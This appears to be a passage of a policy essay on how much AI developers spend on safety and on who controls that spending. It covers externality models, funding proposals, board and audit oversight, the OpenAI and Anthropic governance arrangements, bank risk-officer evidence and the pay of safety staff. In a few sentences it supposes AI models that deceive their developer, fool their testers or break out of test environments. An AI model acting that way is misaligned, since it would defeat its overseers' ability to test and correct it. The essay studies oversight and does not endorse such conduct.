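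Anthropic's recent conduct does not fit well with the simplest version of the racing argument. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the company's October prospectus as saying that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but a month later Anthropic unilaterally postponed a training run. In Gan's model, when one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so risk falls much less than it would under a rule that applied to every lab.

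### Does safety sell?

The obvious reply to the externality argument is that customers want safe products, so a developer that spends more on safety should win more business. A hospital, for example, would rather buy a model that keeps patients' records private. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand.

If every safety dollar in the example brings in 50 cents of revenue, and we ignore the cost of serving the extra customers, safety costs the company half as much and its best spending doubles from $347 million to $693 million. The effect on the best amount for society depends on where the revenue comes from.

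| What each safety dollar earns | Best for the company | Best for society | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $347 million | $1,498 million | $1,151 million |
| 50 cents of new value | $693 million | $1,844 million | $1,151 million |
| 50 cents taken from rivals | $693 million | $1,498 million | $805 million |

If the hospital would not otherwise have used AI, the revenue reflects new value. Safety then costs society half as much too, so society should buy more of it, and the gap doesn't shrink at all. If the hospital merely switched from another developer, society has gained nothing from the sale and its best amount stays where it was. The company moves closer to it but would need 90 cents back on every dollar to get all the way. (At more than a dollar back, it would gladly buy the work without being asked.)

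So safety can help sell a product while the company still spends too little on it. Some safety work also attracts customers more than other work does. The hospital will notice if a model leaks records, but it cannot easily tell whether the model would deceive its own developer, and it has no special reason to pay for research that prevents a pandemic among people who are not its patients. The developer may therefore shift money toward the safety work customers can see and away from the rest.

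A reputation for caution can help with recruitment, too. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and has since left. According to The State of AI, he told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. The same commentary calls the company's warnings about extinction useful product differentiation. The Morningstar analyst wants investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models, which suggests that investors like safety until it reduces the company's sales.

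### Lawsuits and reputation

Liability is the textbook remedy for an externality. If courts made a developer pay for all the harm it caused, λ would be 100 percent and the company would choose the level of safety spending that is best for society, without any outside body setting its budget.

A company can lose only what it has. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the filing thezvi quotes. That would cover about 13 percent of a $1 trillion disaster. Its shareholders could lose much more than that, because the company was worth $965 billion at its last funding round before it went public. If a $1 trillion disaster destroyed the company, their losses would nearly equal the harm, so this reason to underspend on safety would be weak.

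For larger disasters, a developer's own incentive to spend on safety stops growing, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. Thezvi makes this point when comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds as investments. The company might kill everyone, but "in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, which puts the lives of some 340 million Americans at $3,400 trillion. A developer worth $965 billion could lose less than a thirtieth of 1 percent of that. With the invented values of p0 and k from before, such a company would spend about $1.5 billion on safety whether the disaster threatened $1 trillion of harm or $3,400 trillion, while the best amount for society would rise from about $1.5 billion to $5.6 billion.

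Even after a smaller disaster, such as a cyberattack, victims would have to prove which model the attackers used and that better safeguards would have stopped them. Securities law forces a company to disclose dangers, but mainly those that threaten its investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's prospectus has little about the risks to the public, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

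Reputational damage comes faster than a court judgment. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this damage as a chance that people discover a developer has ignored safety precautions, after which nobody adopts its product. Suppose that cutting corners would raise a company's market share from 50 to 60 percent if nobody found out. Even before counting the money saved, cutting corners raises the company's expected share unless the chance of discovery is at least one in six. A chance that high seems plausible for a sloppy product launch, but less so for research that a company quietly never did, because there is nothing to discover.

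Developers also share a reputation. In a passage quoted by Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models were not to blame. This gives a careful company a reason to want rules for its rivals. But it also means that a careless company bears only part of the damage it causes, and that a careful company's safety spending benefits rivals who don't pay for it.

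### How much would be enough?

The best-known proposal is for major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets towards safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and their co-authors made it in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in 2024. The work they had in mind ranges from testing whether a model is inclined to use dangerous capabilities to building defences against AI-enabled biological attacks and large-scale influence operations.

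They justify the figure by the size of the stakes, not by a calculation. It is a share of research and development, whereas OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had already secured. The difference is large for a developer that spends most of its compute on research. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one such lab, which spent at most 27 percent of its compute budget on serving paying customers. If all the rest counted as research and development, a third of it would be about a quarter of the lab's compute spending.

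A fixed share also fits the externality model poorly, because in that model the right amount depends on the danger and on what the money achieves, not on the size of the research budget. The best defence of a fixed share is that danger tends to grow with capability research, so a rule tied to the research budget makes safety spending grow too. That makes one-third a reasonable opening demand in a negotiation, but hard to defend against someone who proposes a fifth or a half.

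In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) tried to calculate the right amount for society as a whole. He starts from the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US economic output per person (about $85,000).

His risk curve has the same exponential shape as the one above, except that some of the risk remains however much society spends. In the main case, the chance of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a year's economic output would eliminate half of that removable part. The main case also gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1 percent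 to 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives a best spending level between 5.9 and 29.5 percent of GDP.

Since nobody knows the right assumptions, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. For example, he let the risk range from 0 to 2 percent, and the share of it that spending could remove range from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

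That spread is the most informative part, because the large average depends on how well money can buy safety. Jones's range for this runs from useless to almost completely effective. He also sets no limit on how fast the field could absorb the money. An average of 8.1 percent would be nearly $6,900 per American per year, or roughly $2.3 trillion in total, and there may not be enough people who know how to do the research.

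No developer could pay such a sum. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion. Jones's estimate therefore supports public spending on safety much more directly than it supports any particular budget for a company's safety team. He describes the externalities from the labs' actions as huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

### Why spending is a poor measure of safety

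In the first example, if better researchers double k, each dollar achieves twice as much. The best amount for society falls from $1,498 million to $922 million, and the remaining chance of disaster halves to 0.025 percent. If each developer spends the best amount for society, the one with better researchers has the smaller safety budget but is safer, so an outsider who compared only the budgets would rank the two companies in the wrong order.

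In Gan's work on compute, safety knowledge gained early makes every later model less dangerous, so a lab benefits less from the same total safety compute if it uses most of it late. Returns also diminish quickly under his assumptions. A lab that quadruples the share of compute it gives to safety learns only one and a half times as fast, because half of its normal learning needs no dedicated compute.

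For this reason, more safety spending does little to offset the risk from a race in his model. Raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. Keeping the share at 5 percent but adding a common rule on the pace of research lowers it to 4 percent. The exact figures depend on his assumptions, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that the safety budget alone can fix the problem. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors also say they do not know whether technical work can solve the main problems in time, and that extreme governance measures would be needed if safety remains too difficult.

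High safety spending can be a sign of danger. A developer whose models keep breaking out of their test environments needs more monitoring than one whose models don't, and may also spend heavily on cleaning up afterwards. Some of the most valuable precautions hardly appear in a safety budget. When Anthropic postponed its training run, the main drawback was the delay to a more powerful model, which did not come out of any safety team's budget.

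Spending is still an attractive target because accountants can check it, whereas even experts can only estimate the chance of a disaster. But a company required to spend a set amount on safety can relabel existing work as safety work, so the spending figure becomes less informative once someone starts enforcing it.

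## Board control of the safety budget

Companies have long employed people whose findings can embarrass management, and have developed ways to keep management from underfunding them. The best-developed example is internal audit, a team that checks whether the company's controls work. At a bank, internal auditors might pull 200 loan files and find that the lending department skipped the credit check in 30 of them. If the head of lending could cut the auditors' budget, the auditors would soon start to avoid examining that department.

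### How companies fund their auditors

The usual solution is for the auditors to report to the board. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' Global Internal Audit Standards, which took effect in January 2025, the board approves the audit plan and budget. It also authorises the appointment and removal of the team's head, the chief audit executive, and meets that person without senior management present. A chief audit executive who has too few staff to carry out the plan must tell the board what effects the shortage will have.

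The previous edition of the standards listed approving the chief audit executive's pay among the ways a board keeps auditors independent. The current edition only has the board give senior management its views on that person's performance and pay, though a board can still insist on deciding the pay itself. The standards bind auditors, not companies, so a board does not break the law by ignoring them.

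US law goes further for outside auditors. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 puts the audit committee of a listed company's board in charge of appointing, paying and overseeing the company's outside auditor. Every committee member must be an independent director. The committee can also hire lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", to pay the auditor and these advisers.

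If the committee suspects fraud and wants to spend $8 million on an investigation, the company must provide the $8 million even if the finance director thinks $3 million is enough, because the committee sets the amount.

This right to funding covers the accounting firm and the committee's own advisers, but not the internal audit team or a safety team. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, which Anthropic (2026) chose for its November share offering, proposed a similar rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. Under the Act, Anthropic's audit committee can make the company pay for a forensic accountant, but a director who wants an expert to check whether a model can fool its testers has no such right.

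### What auditors could do for a safety team

Schuett argues that AI developers need internal audit because outside directors hear about risk mainly from executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. In his scheme, a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust that report. For example, researchers who test a model for dangerous capabilities often work with the people who want to release it, so auditors could sit in when the researchers discuss the results and challenge interpretations that favor release.

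Auditors could also check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it will use. Some frameworks commit the developer to pause if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause costs so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate, and Schuett worries that they will treat the assessment as a formality.

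He acknowledges that internal audit could delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that added weeks or months to that. Managers also find informal ways to influence internal auditors, so he wants outside auditors as well. Another difficulty is that few people know both auditing and AI. He argues that society should not rely on developers to adopt internal audit voluntarily. He expects that AI regulation will eventually be needed, and says it may require developers to have internal auditors.

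The independence he describes protects the auditors but not the researchers whose work they examine. Ten auditors with a secure budget could report every quarter that the alignment team had no chips, but this would help the team only if the directors acted on the reports.

Internal auditors could tell directors about risks that many would not otherwise know about. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the practical choices, starting with what the auditors should examine. They could test the model or the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring. They could also examine governance, including who may approve a release and who may override a safeguard. Tests of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. Governance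 audits are cheaper and stay valid longer.

A governance audit of OpenAI's promise to give 20 percent of its compute to safety work could have shown the directors within a few months that nobody had settled how to calculate that share.

Timing the audits is harder. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models appear about every 110 days, so three could be released between annual audits. They recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. On staffing, they favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because giving a team of outsiders full access to a developer's secrets would create a security risk. A purely internal team may be too close to the people it audits.

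The European Union already pushes developers in this direction through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories are expected to make somebody responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Their management body is also expected to oversee whether the people who manage severe risks get suitable staff, money and compute. This comes close to making safety resources a board matter, but overseeing is weaker than approving, and the company itself makes the first judgment about what is suitable.

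### Copying the arrangement for safety work

A developer could go further and fund its safety team the way companies fund internal audit, with a committee of outside directors approving the budget. For example, the head of safety might ask for 8 percent of the company's compute, management might argue for 5 percent, and the committee might approve 7 percent. If a popular product ran short of chips in April and management wanted 2 percentage points back, it would have to ask the committee. The committee could meet that week and would have $5 million of its own to hire people who understand the affected experiments. Only the committee could remove the head of safety, so management couldn't fire her for objecting.

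Boards already have this kind of control over auditors, so no developer would have to wait for a new law. But an audit team is small and uses little that other teams want, whereas a safety team competes for the company's scarcest resource. Directors who set the safety team's share therefore also decide how much is left for products and capability research.

Control by a board committee suits pre-release testing better than alignment research. Employees who test whether a model is too dangerous to release do much the same job as auditors, and directors can see why the people who want the release should not control the testers' budget. Alignment researchers are trying to invent something, so to fund them well the committee would have to judge whether an idea is promising, and it has no obvious advantage over a research executive in doing that. The committee could sensibly control the testers'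 budget in detail and guarantee the researchers a multi-year minimum, leaving management to choose the research projects.

### OpenAI's committee can stop a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with real power, but little of it concerns money. The clearest public account of the committee's position is a memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27, 2025, when the company was reorganising its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which controls the corporation through its power to appoint and remove directors.

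Clause 11 lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model. The committee can do so even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds, so management cannot avoid these measures just by citing a test result.

Several other clauses strengthen the committee. Under clause 9, a contract that OpenAI must show the Attorney General is to give the committee an effective approval right over the corporation's actions on safety and security. Under clause 10, the committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. The first chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees, and receives the information that the corporation's directors regularly get.

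Clause 8, the most unusual, requires the corporation's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance the two. If the size of the safety budget counts as a safety issue, OpenAI's board could not lawfully cut it simply to raise profits. But directors could probably justify a cut by arguing that a better product serves OpenAI's mission, which is for advanced AI to benefit everyone.

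None of the memorandum's 28 clauses expressly gives the committee control over a safety team's budget, headcount, leadership or pay. OpenAI must warn the Attorney General before it makes a material change to the committee's authority, but not before it closes a safety team. Clause 16 requires a separate compensation committee but doesn't mention safety staff.

The approval right in clause 9, which concerns the company's processes and practices for developing and deploying models, might cover some of these decisions. A lawyer could argue that disbanding the team that tests new models is a change of process that needs the committee's approval. That argument would be much harder to make about a refusal to lend extra chips to researchers who study systems that don't exist yet. The full September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers may settle the point, but the memorandum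 quotes only a phrase from it.

Clause 13, which has the strongest language about resources, requires the corporation to give the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff, models and other support the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could perhaps use this power to borrow engineers and run its own safety tests. But because the power is meant to obtain support for the nonprofit, it would be a strange way to increase the budget of a team that works for the corporation.

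| | Internal audit, under the profession's standards | Outside auditor, under Sarbanes-Oxley | OpenAI's safety teams, under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Board approves it | Audit committee sets it | No express rule |
| Choosing and removing the head or firm | Board authorises it | Audit committee decides | No express rule |
| Pay | Board gives its views | Audit committee decides | No express rule |

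Even so, a committee that can stop a release has a lot of bargaining power. It could refuse to approve a model until the company hires more testers, and a company losing sales every week would probably hire them. This leverage works best for safety work that a particular release depends on. No release depended on the Superalignment team's results, so the committee could hardly have held back a chatbot in 2024 because the company had neglected a problem it expected to face years later.

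Some of the people who would exercise these powers also sit on both the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards. The memorandum requires only two of the nonprofit's directors, the committee's chair and one other, to stay off the corporation's board, and it gave OpenAI a year to arrange the second. If the nonprofit disagrees with the corporation, many of its directors may therefore be opposing decisions they helped make on the corporation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each.

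### Anthropic's trust can replace directors

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that becoming a public benefit corporation allowed the company's directors to weigh the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust, which has five trustees when full, to choose most of the board. In November 2026, investors could buy 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, without gaining the power to choose that majority.

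The trust exercises this power through a single special share, which also lets it remove the directors it elects, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The seven co-founders hold another special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and each founder still with the company gets one vote on how to use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that general matters include the election of some directors. The founders can therefore decide who fills the remaining seats.

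Accounts of the prospectus differ on how firm the trust's majority is. NDTV Profit and Financial Express treat the trust as able to fill all of the majority seats. The blogger thezvi calls one of those seats "trickier" than the others, and adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seat could decide whether the trust has a majority. On a board of seven, for example, a trust with four seats would lose its majority if it lost one.

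These accounts describe no power for the trust to set a safety budget. If the safety team lost a few thousand chips, the trustees could complain, or they could replace directors, who could then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors would be a slow and drastic way to recover the chips. That power is better suited to a lasting disagreement about the company's direction, though the threat of using it may also make directors listen to a trustee's complaint.

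Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. A board committee has the powers that its board delegates to it, so Anthropic's directors could let these two approve the safety budget without asking shareholders. Narasimhan knows a lot about testing dangerous products before selling them, but he also has a large company to run and would need someone to tell him whether an alignment experiment was worth its compute.

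Because the trust can elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some governance rules, including the requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. A structure meant to make directors more independent of the company's ordinary pressures has thus allowed a senior executive to help choose board candidates.

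### What developers promise in writing

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down more about board oversight than most AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 criteria, from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment, and averaged the scores, weighted by importance. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

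The median company scored 18 percent overall and 20 percent on governance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent. Results were uneven on the criteria that matter most for board control.

| Criterion | Highest scores | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90%; Anthropic, 25% | Nine companies at 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic, 75% | Google DeepMind at 10%, ten companies at 0% |
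| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Three companies at 25%, eight at 0% |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50%; Anthropic and G42, 25% | Two companies at 10%, seven at 0% |

OpenAI scored 90 percent for its board committee and 0 for internal audit. Its framework lets the board demand reports and reverse management's decisions, but doesn't provide for auditors who could tell the board when a report is wrong.

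The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed required one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources" to carry it out. This duty to fund safety work was unusually explicit. Employees could report violations to the officer anonymously, and Anthropic promised a way to take complaints about the officer's own conduct to the board.

A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because the assessment covers what the frameworks promise. A developer would score badly if it had excellent auditors but a short document, and well if it promised auditors and never hired them. Some judgments are also out of date. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, when they could find no dedicated board committee for risk, and Anthropic has one now. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write the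 framework that came third.

A developer could raise its score to 75 percent by adopting, for each governance criterion, the best commitment that any of the twelve has already made. Commitments written into a developer's framework could also have some legal force, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A promise that directors would approve the safety budget might then be enforceable, although a developer with billions in revenue could afford the fine.

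### The weekend OpenAI's board lost

A board's formal powers matter only if its directors know when to use them and can make their decisions last. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors had voted to remove him. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Late on November 21, the company announced an agreement for Altman to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

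Helen Toner, one of the three, later said that the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman's supporters dispute her description of him. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the new board found a breakdown in trust, and concluded that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal and that Altman's conduct did not require it.

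The directors were not fighting over a safety budget, and Schuett is right that it is hard to tell what internal auditors would have changed. Auditors might have given the board evidence to show employees, who heard only a vague accusation. But auditors would not have changed the employees' financial interests. Many staff expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman.

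The episode weakens the case for board control because the threat of dismissal backs every other order a board gives. If management ignores an instruction to give the safety team 7 percent of compute, the directors can complain, cut bonuses and finally fire someone. A chief executive who knows that the staff would leave with him has less to fear at each of these steps. A failed attempt to remove him may also harm the safety team, as most of Kahn's sources said happened to the Superalignment team.

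An order about a budget, however, is much less dramatic than a dismissal. Seven hundred engineers threatened to resign when they thought they were losing their leader and perhaps a lot of money. They would be very unlikely to do so because a committee moved 2 percent of the chips to another team. A board with clear authority over the safety budget would also use it every year, which would put directors in a stronger position than if they used it only once, in a crisis.

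If thezvi is right that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, then in a similar fight there they could vote instead of threatening to leave.

### What happened at banks

Banks have tried a similar arrangement. Many employ a chief risk officer, who judges whether the bank is lending or trading too dangerously. The officer is often unwelcome among traders, as a safety team is just before a launch. At some banks the officer reports to the chief executive, and at others directly to the board.

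Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared US banks' governance before the crisis with their performance in 2007 and 2008, allowing for differences such as board size, board independence and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity. Most of them still lost money for their shareholders, but less than the other banks did. Having more independent directors was not reliably linked to better performance.

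This is encouraging for board control, although independent directors were apparently not enough by themselves. They seem to have done better when someone who understood the risks could bring them bad news without going through the chief executive.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reached a compatible result with a broader measure, an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. The index included factors such as the risk officer's seniority and how often the board's risk committee met. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

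Neither study could assign reporting lines at random. A cautious bank may let its risk officer report to the board and also avoid bad mortgages. If caution explains both, changing the reporting line at a reckless bank would do little. Aebi and colleagues also had to collect their reporting-line data by hand, which limited them to a fairly small group of banks and one crisis.

A third study suggests that appointing a chief risk officer can backfire. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed more than 150 large US banks and found that those which appointed one went on to hold more of the new and risky derivatives. It suggests this happened because many risk officers saw their job as increasing returns for a given amount of risk, and because traders became less careful once somebody else was responsible for caution. The second reason lends some support to the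 worry that a well-protected safety team would make everyone else at a developer less careful.

A bank's board can also tell more easily whether its risk officer is right, because banks have decades of data on how often borrowers default and government examiners check their books. A head of safety who warns that next year's model might deceive its overseers has no such record to show the directors. They will have to decide how much to believe her, and the chief executive will usually meet with them more often than she does.

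Aebi and colleagues measured success by what shareholders earned. Reporting to the board seems to have protected the banks' owners from their managers. The same arrangement might not protect the public from an AI developer, since even a fully informed board might serve only the shareholders. OpenAI's clause 8 is meant to address this by requiring directors to disregard shareholders' interests when safety is at stake. Directors would find this harder in a year when the company had to raise money from those shareholders to pay for its chips.

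## Pay, promotion and dismissal of safety staff

A board committee could secure the safety team's budget and chips and still get biased advice. Safety researchers have careers and annual reviews to consider, and they usually own shares in the company. If the executive who wants to release a model in March also decides in April whether to promote its chief tester, the tester has a reason to find the model acceptable. The directors cannot easily tell whether that affected her report.

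A company can separately change the level of a safety employee's pay, its form (the mix of salary, bonus and equity) and who judges her performance. Equity usually vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it in instalments over several years. Whoever judges her performance can influence her raises, her promotion and whether she keeps her job. A company could pay its head of safety $2 million a year entirely in cash, which would remove her stake in the share price, and still let the head of product write her annual review. It could also pay her mostly in shares and have outside directors write the review.

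### A recommendation that costs $120,000

Suppose a researcher owns $3 million of her employer's shares and is thinking of recommending a three-month delay to a new model. She expects the delay to cut the share price by 4 percent, so she would lose $120,000 if the company took her advice. That gives her a financial reason not to recommend the delay, even if nobody threatens her.

A safety tester probably wouldn't feel that she was selling her opinion. Test results are often ambiguous, and she has to decide which ones to look at again. She might repeat a test that the model failed, in case there was a mistake, but not think to repeat one that it passed.

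Equity gives a safety researcher the same incentive to underrate danger that her employer has. The usual defence of equity is that shareholders also lose when a product causes a disaster, but in this example that gives her only a weak reason to be careful. Suppose a disaster would make her shares worthless, and the delay would remove a 1 percent chance of one. The delay then saves her an expected $30,000 and costs her $120,000. She gains financially from the delay only if it removes more than a 4 percent chance of disaster. This calculation, like the company's, leaves out harm to strangers.

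The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how investors react. If the share price recovers once the model is released, a researcher who doesn't need to sell before then loses little from a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, and a researcher who expected that reaction would have had a financial reason to recommend the delay. In either case, share prices are a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

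Equity also does little to reward ordinary research. One good paper on deceptive models will hardly move the share price of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a researcher's shares give her almost no reason to write it. The shares affect her judgement on the few occasions when her opinion could stop a major release, which is when the company most needs her to be impartial.

Some evidence from banks suggests that owning shares does not make people cautious. In an early version of their study of bank risk management, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) cite Fahlenbrach and Stulz's finding that banks whose chief executives had incentives better aligned with shareholders' interests did worse in the financial crisis. This does not show that equity caused the losses, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no harm from paying chief executives in options. Such comparisons also need care because,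 as Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) note in *Yesterday's Heroes*, risky firms may pay managers more to make up for the risk in their shares, so risk can raise pay just as pay can raise risk.

### Rewarding what a company can count

Instead of shares, a company could pay a bonus for safety work itself, such as a fixed sum for every test completed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why this can backfire. In their model, an employee divides her effort among several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. If a measured task earns a bonus, she forgoes some of that bonus when she works on anything else, so she spends less time on tasks the employer cannot measure.

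Suppose a tester is willing to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. She spends 20 hours running standard tests, which her manager can count, and 20 hours looking for dangers that no existing test covers, a search that may produce nothing for months. Suppose also that each kind of work is useless without the other, so we can measure the value of her week by multiplying the two numbers of hours.

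| | Hours on standard tests | Hours looking for new dangers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus per test | 30 | 12 | 360 |
| Bonus per test, no preference between tasks | 42 | 0 | 0 |

With the bonus, she works two hours longer and the company pays her more, but her work is worth less. In the last row, she finds both tasks equally pleasant, so even a tiny bonus leads her to spend all her time on the standard tests.

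In a case like the last row, the best contract in the model is a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their model can explain fixed pay even when an employer has good, objective measures of output. The result assumes that employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That seems likely for people who chose a career in AI safety, though perhaps less so for a team recruited quickly with large offers.

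The model also supports putting measurable and unmeasurable tasks in different jobs. A developer could then pay bonuses to the people who run standard tests without drawing alignment researchers away from slower work. The testers' bonus would still need care, because a tester who earns $1,000 for each flaw will report forty trivial flaws rather than spend a month confirming a serious one.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

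An employee should be able to leave and criticise the company without losing vested shares. For years, OpenAI's exit documents cast doubt on whether its employees could do so.

On May 17, 2024, in the week that the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, Vox reported on the agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, quotes the report's main findings. The agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it or later broke it could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

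If all of the researcher's $3 million in shares had vested, publicly warning about a dangerous model could have cost the researcher 25 times as much as recommending the delay. The penalty was also largest for people with the most equity, who tend to know the most because they are senior or long-serving.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his admission that there had been "a provision about potential equity cancellation" and that it should never have been in any document. He also said he had not known about it. According to Business Insider, Vox then published documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, for the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity. Several passages gave that company very broad power to take equity back. Altman may have signed the documents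 without reading them, but they still put employees' savings at risk.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23 OpenAI told former employees it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Quartz adds that it released former employees from existing bans, except where OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

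These changes removed the main threat, but they left open whether outspoken employees could sell their shares. OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell on a stock exchange and depended on sales that the company arranged. Shares would be worth less to an employee who was excluded from those sales. That summer, US senators asked whether OpenAI would also remove any terms that could exclude outspoken employees from the sales. OpenAI replied by repeating that it would not cancel vested equity.

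The threat seems to have worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Vox wrote that no former employees were talking before the story broke. If other companies' contracts let them punish safety researchers, and the researchers know that, then never having done so is weak evidence that the researchers can speak freely.

### How banks pay the people who check the traders

If a risk officer's bonus comes out of the profits of the trading desk she monitors, she shares in the gains from risks she fails to stop. Regulators tried to end that arrangement after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, has had principles on pay since 2009. They call for banks to give risk and control staff real authority, pay them independently of the business areas they oversee, and set their pay at a level that matches the importance of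 their role.

The European Union's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to pay control staff according to how well they meet the objectives of their own jobs, regardless of the results of the businesses they check. The board's pay committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. The European Banking Authority adds in its guidelines that most of a control employee's pay should be fixed. The United Kingdom, whose rules came from the EU's, still requires banks to pay control staff independently of the results of the businesses they check.

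AI developers would find the principle harder to apply than banks do. A bank can tie a risk officer's bonus to the quality of her work and pay part of it in the bank's shares, because the trading desk she monitors is only one part of the bank. A frontier developer earns most of its money from a few models, and its safety team checks all of them, so the team oversees nearly the whole business. Paying the team in company shares might satisfy the wording of a bank-style rule, but it would tie the team's wealth to the products it is supposed to judge.

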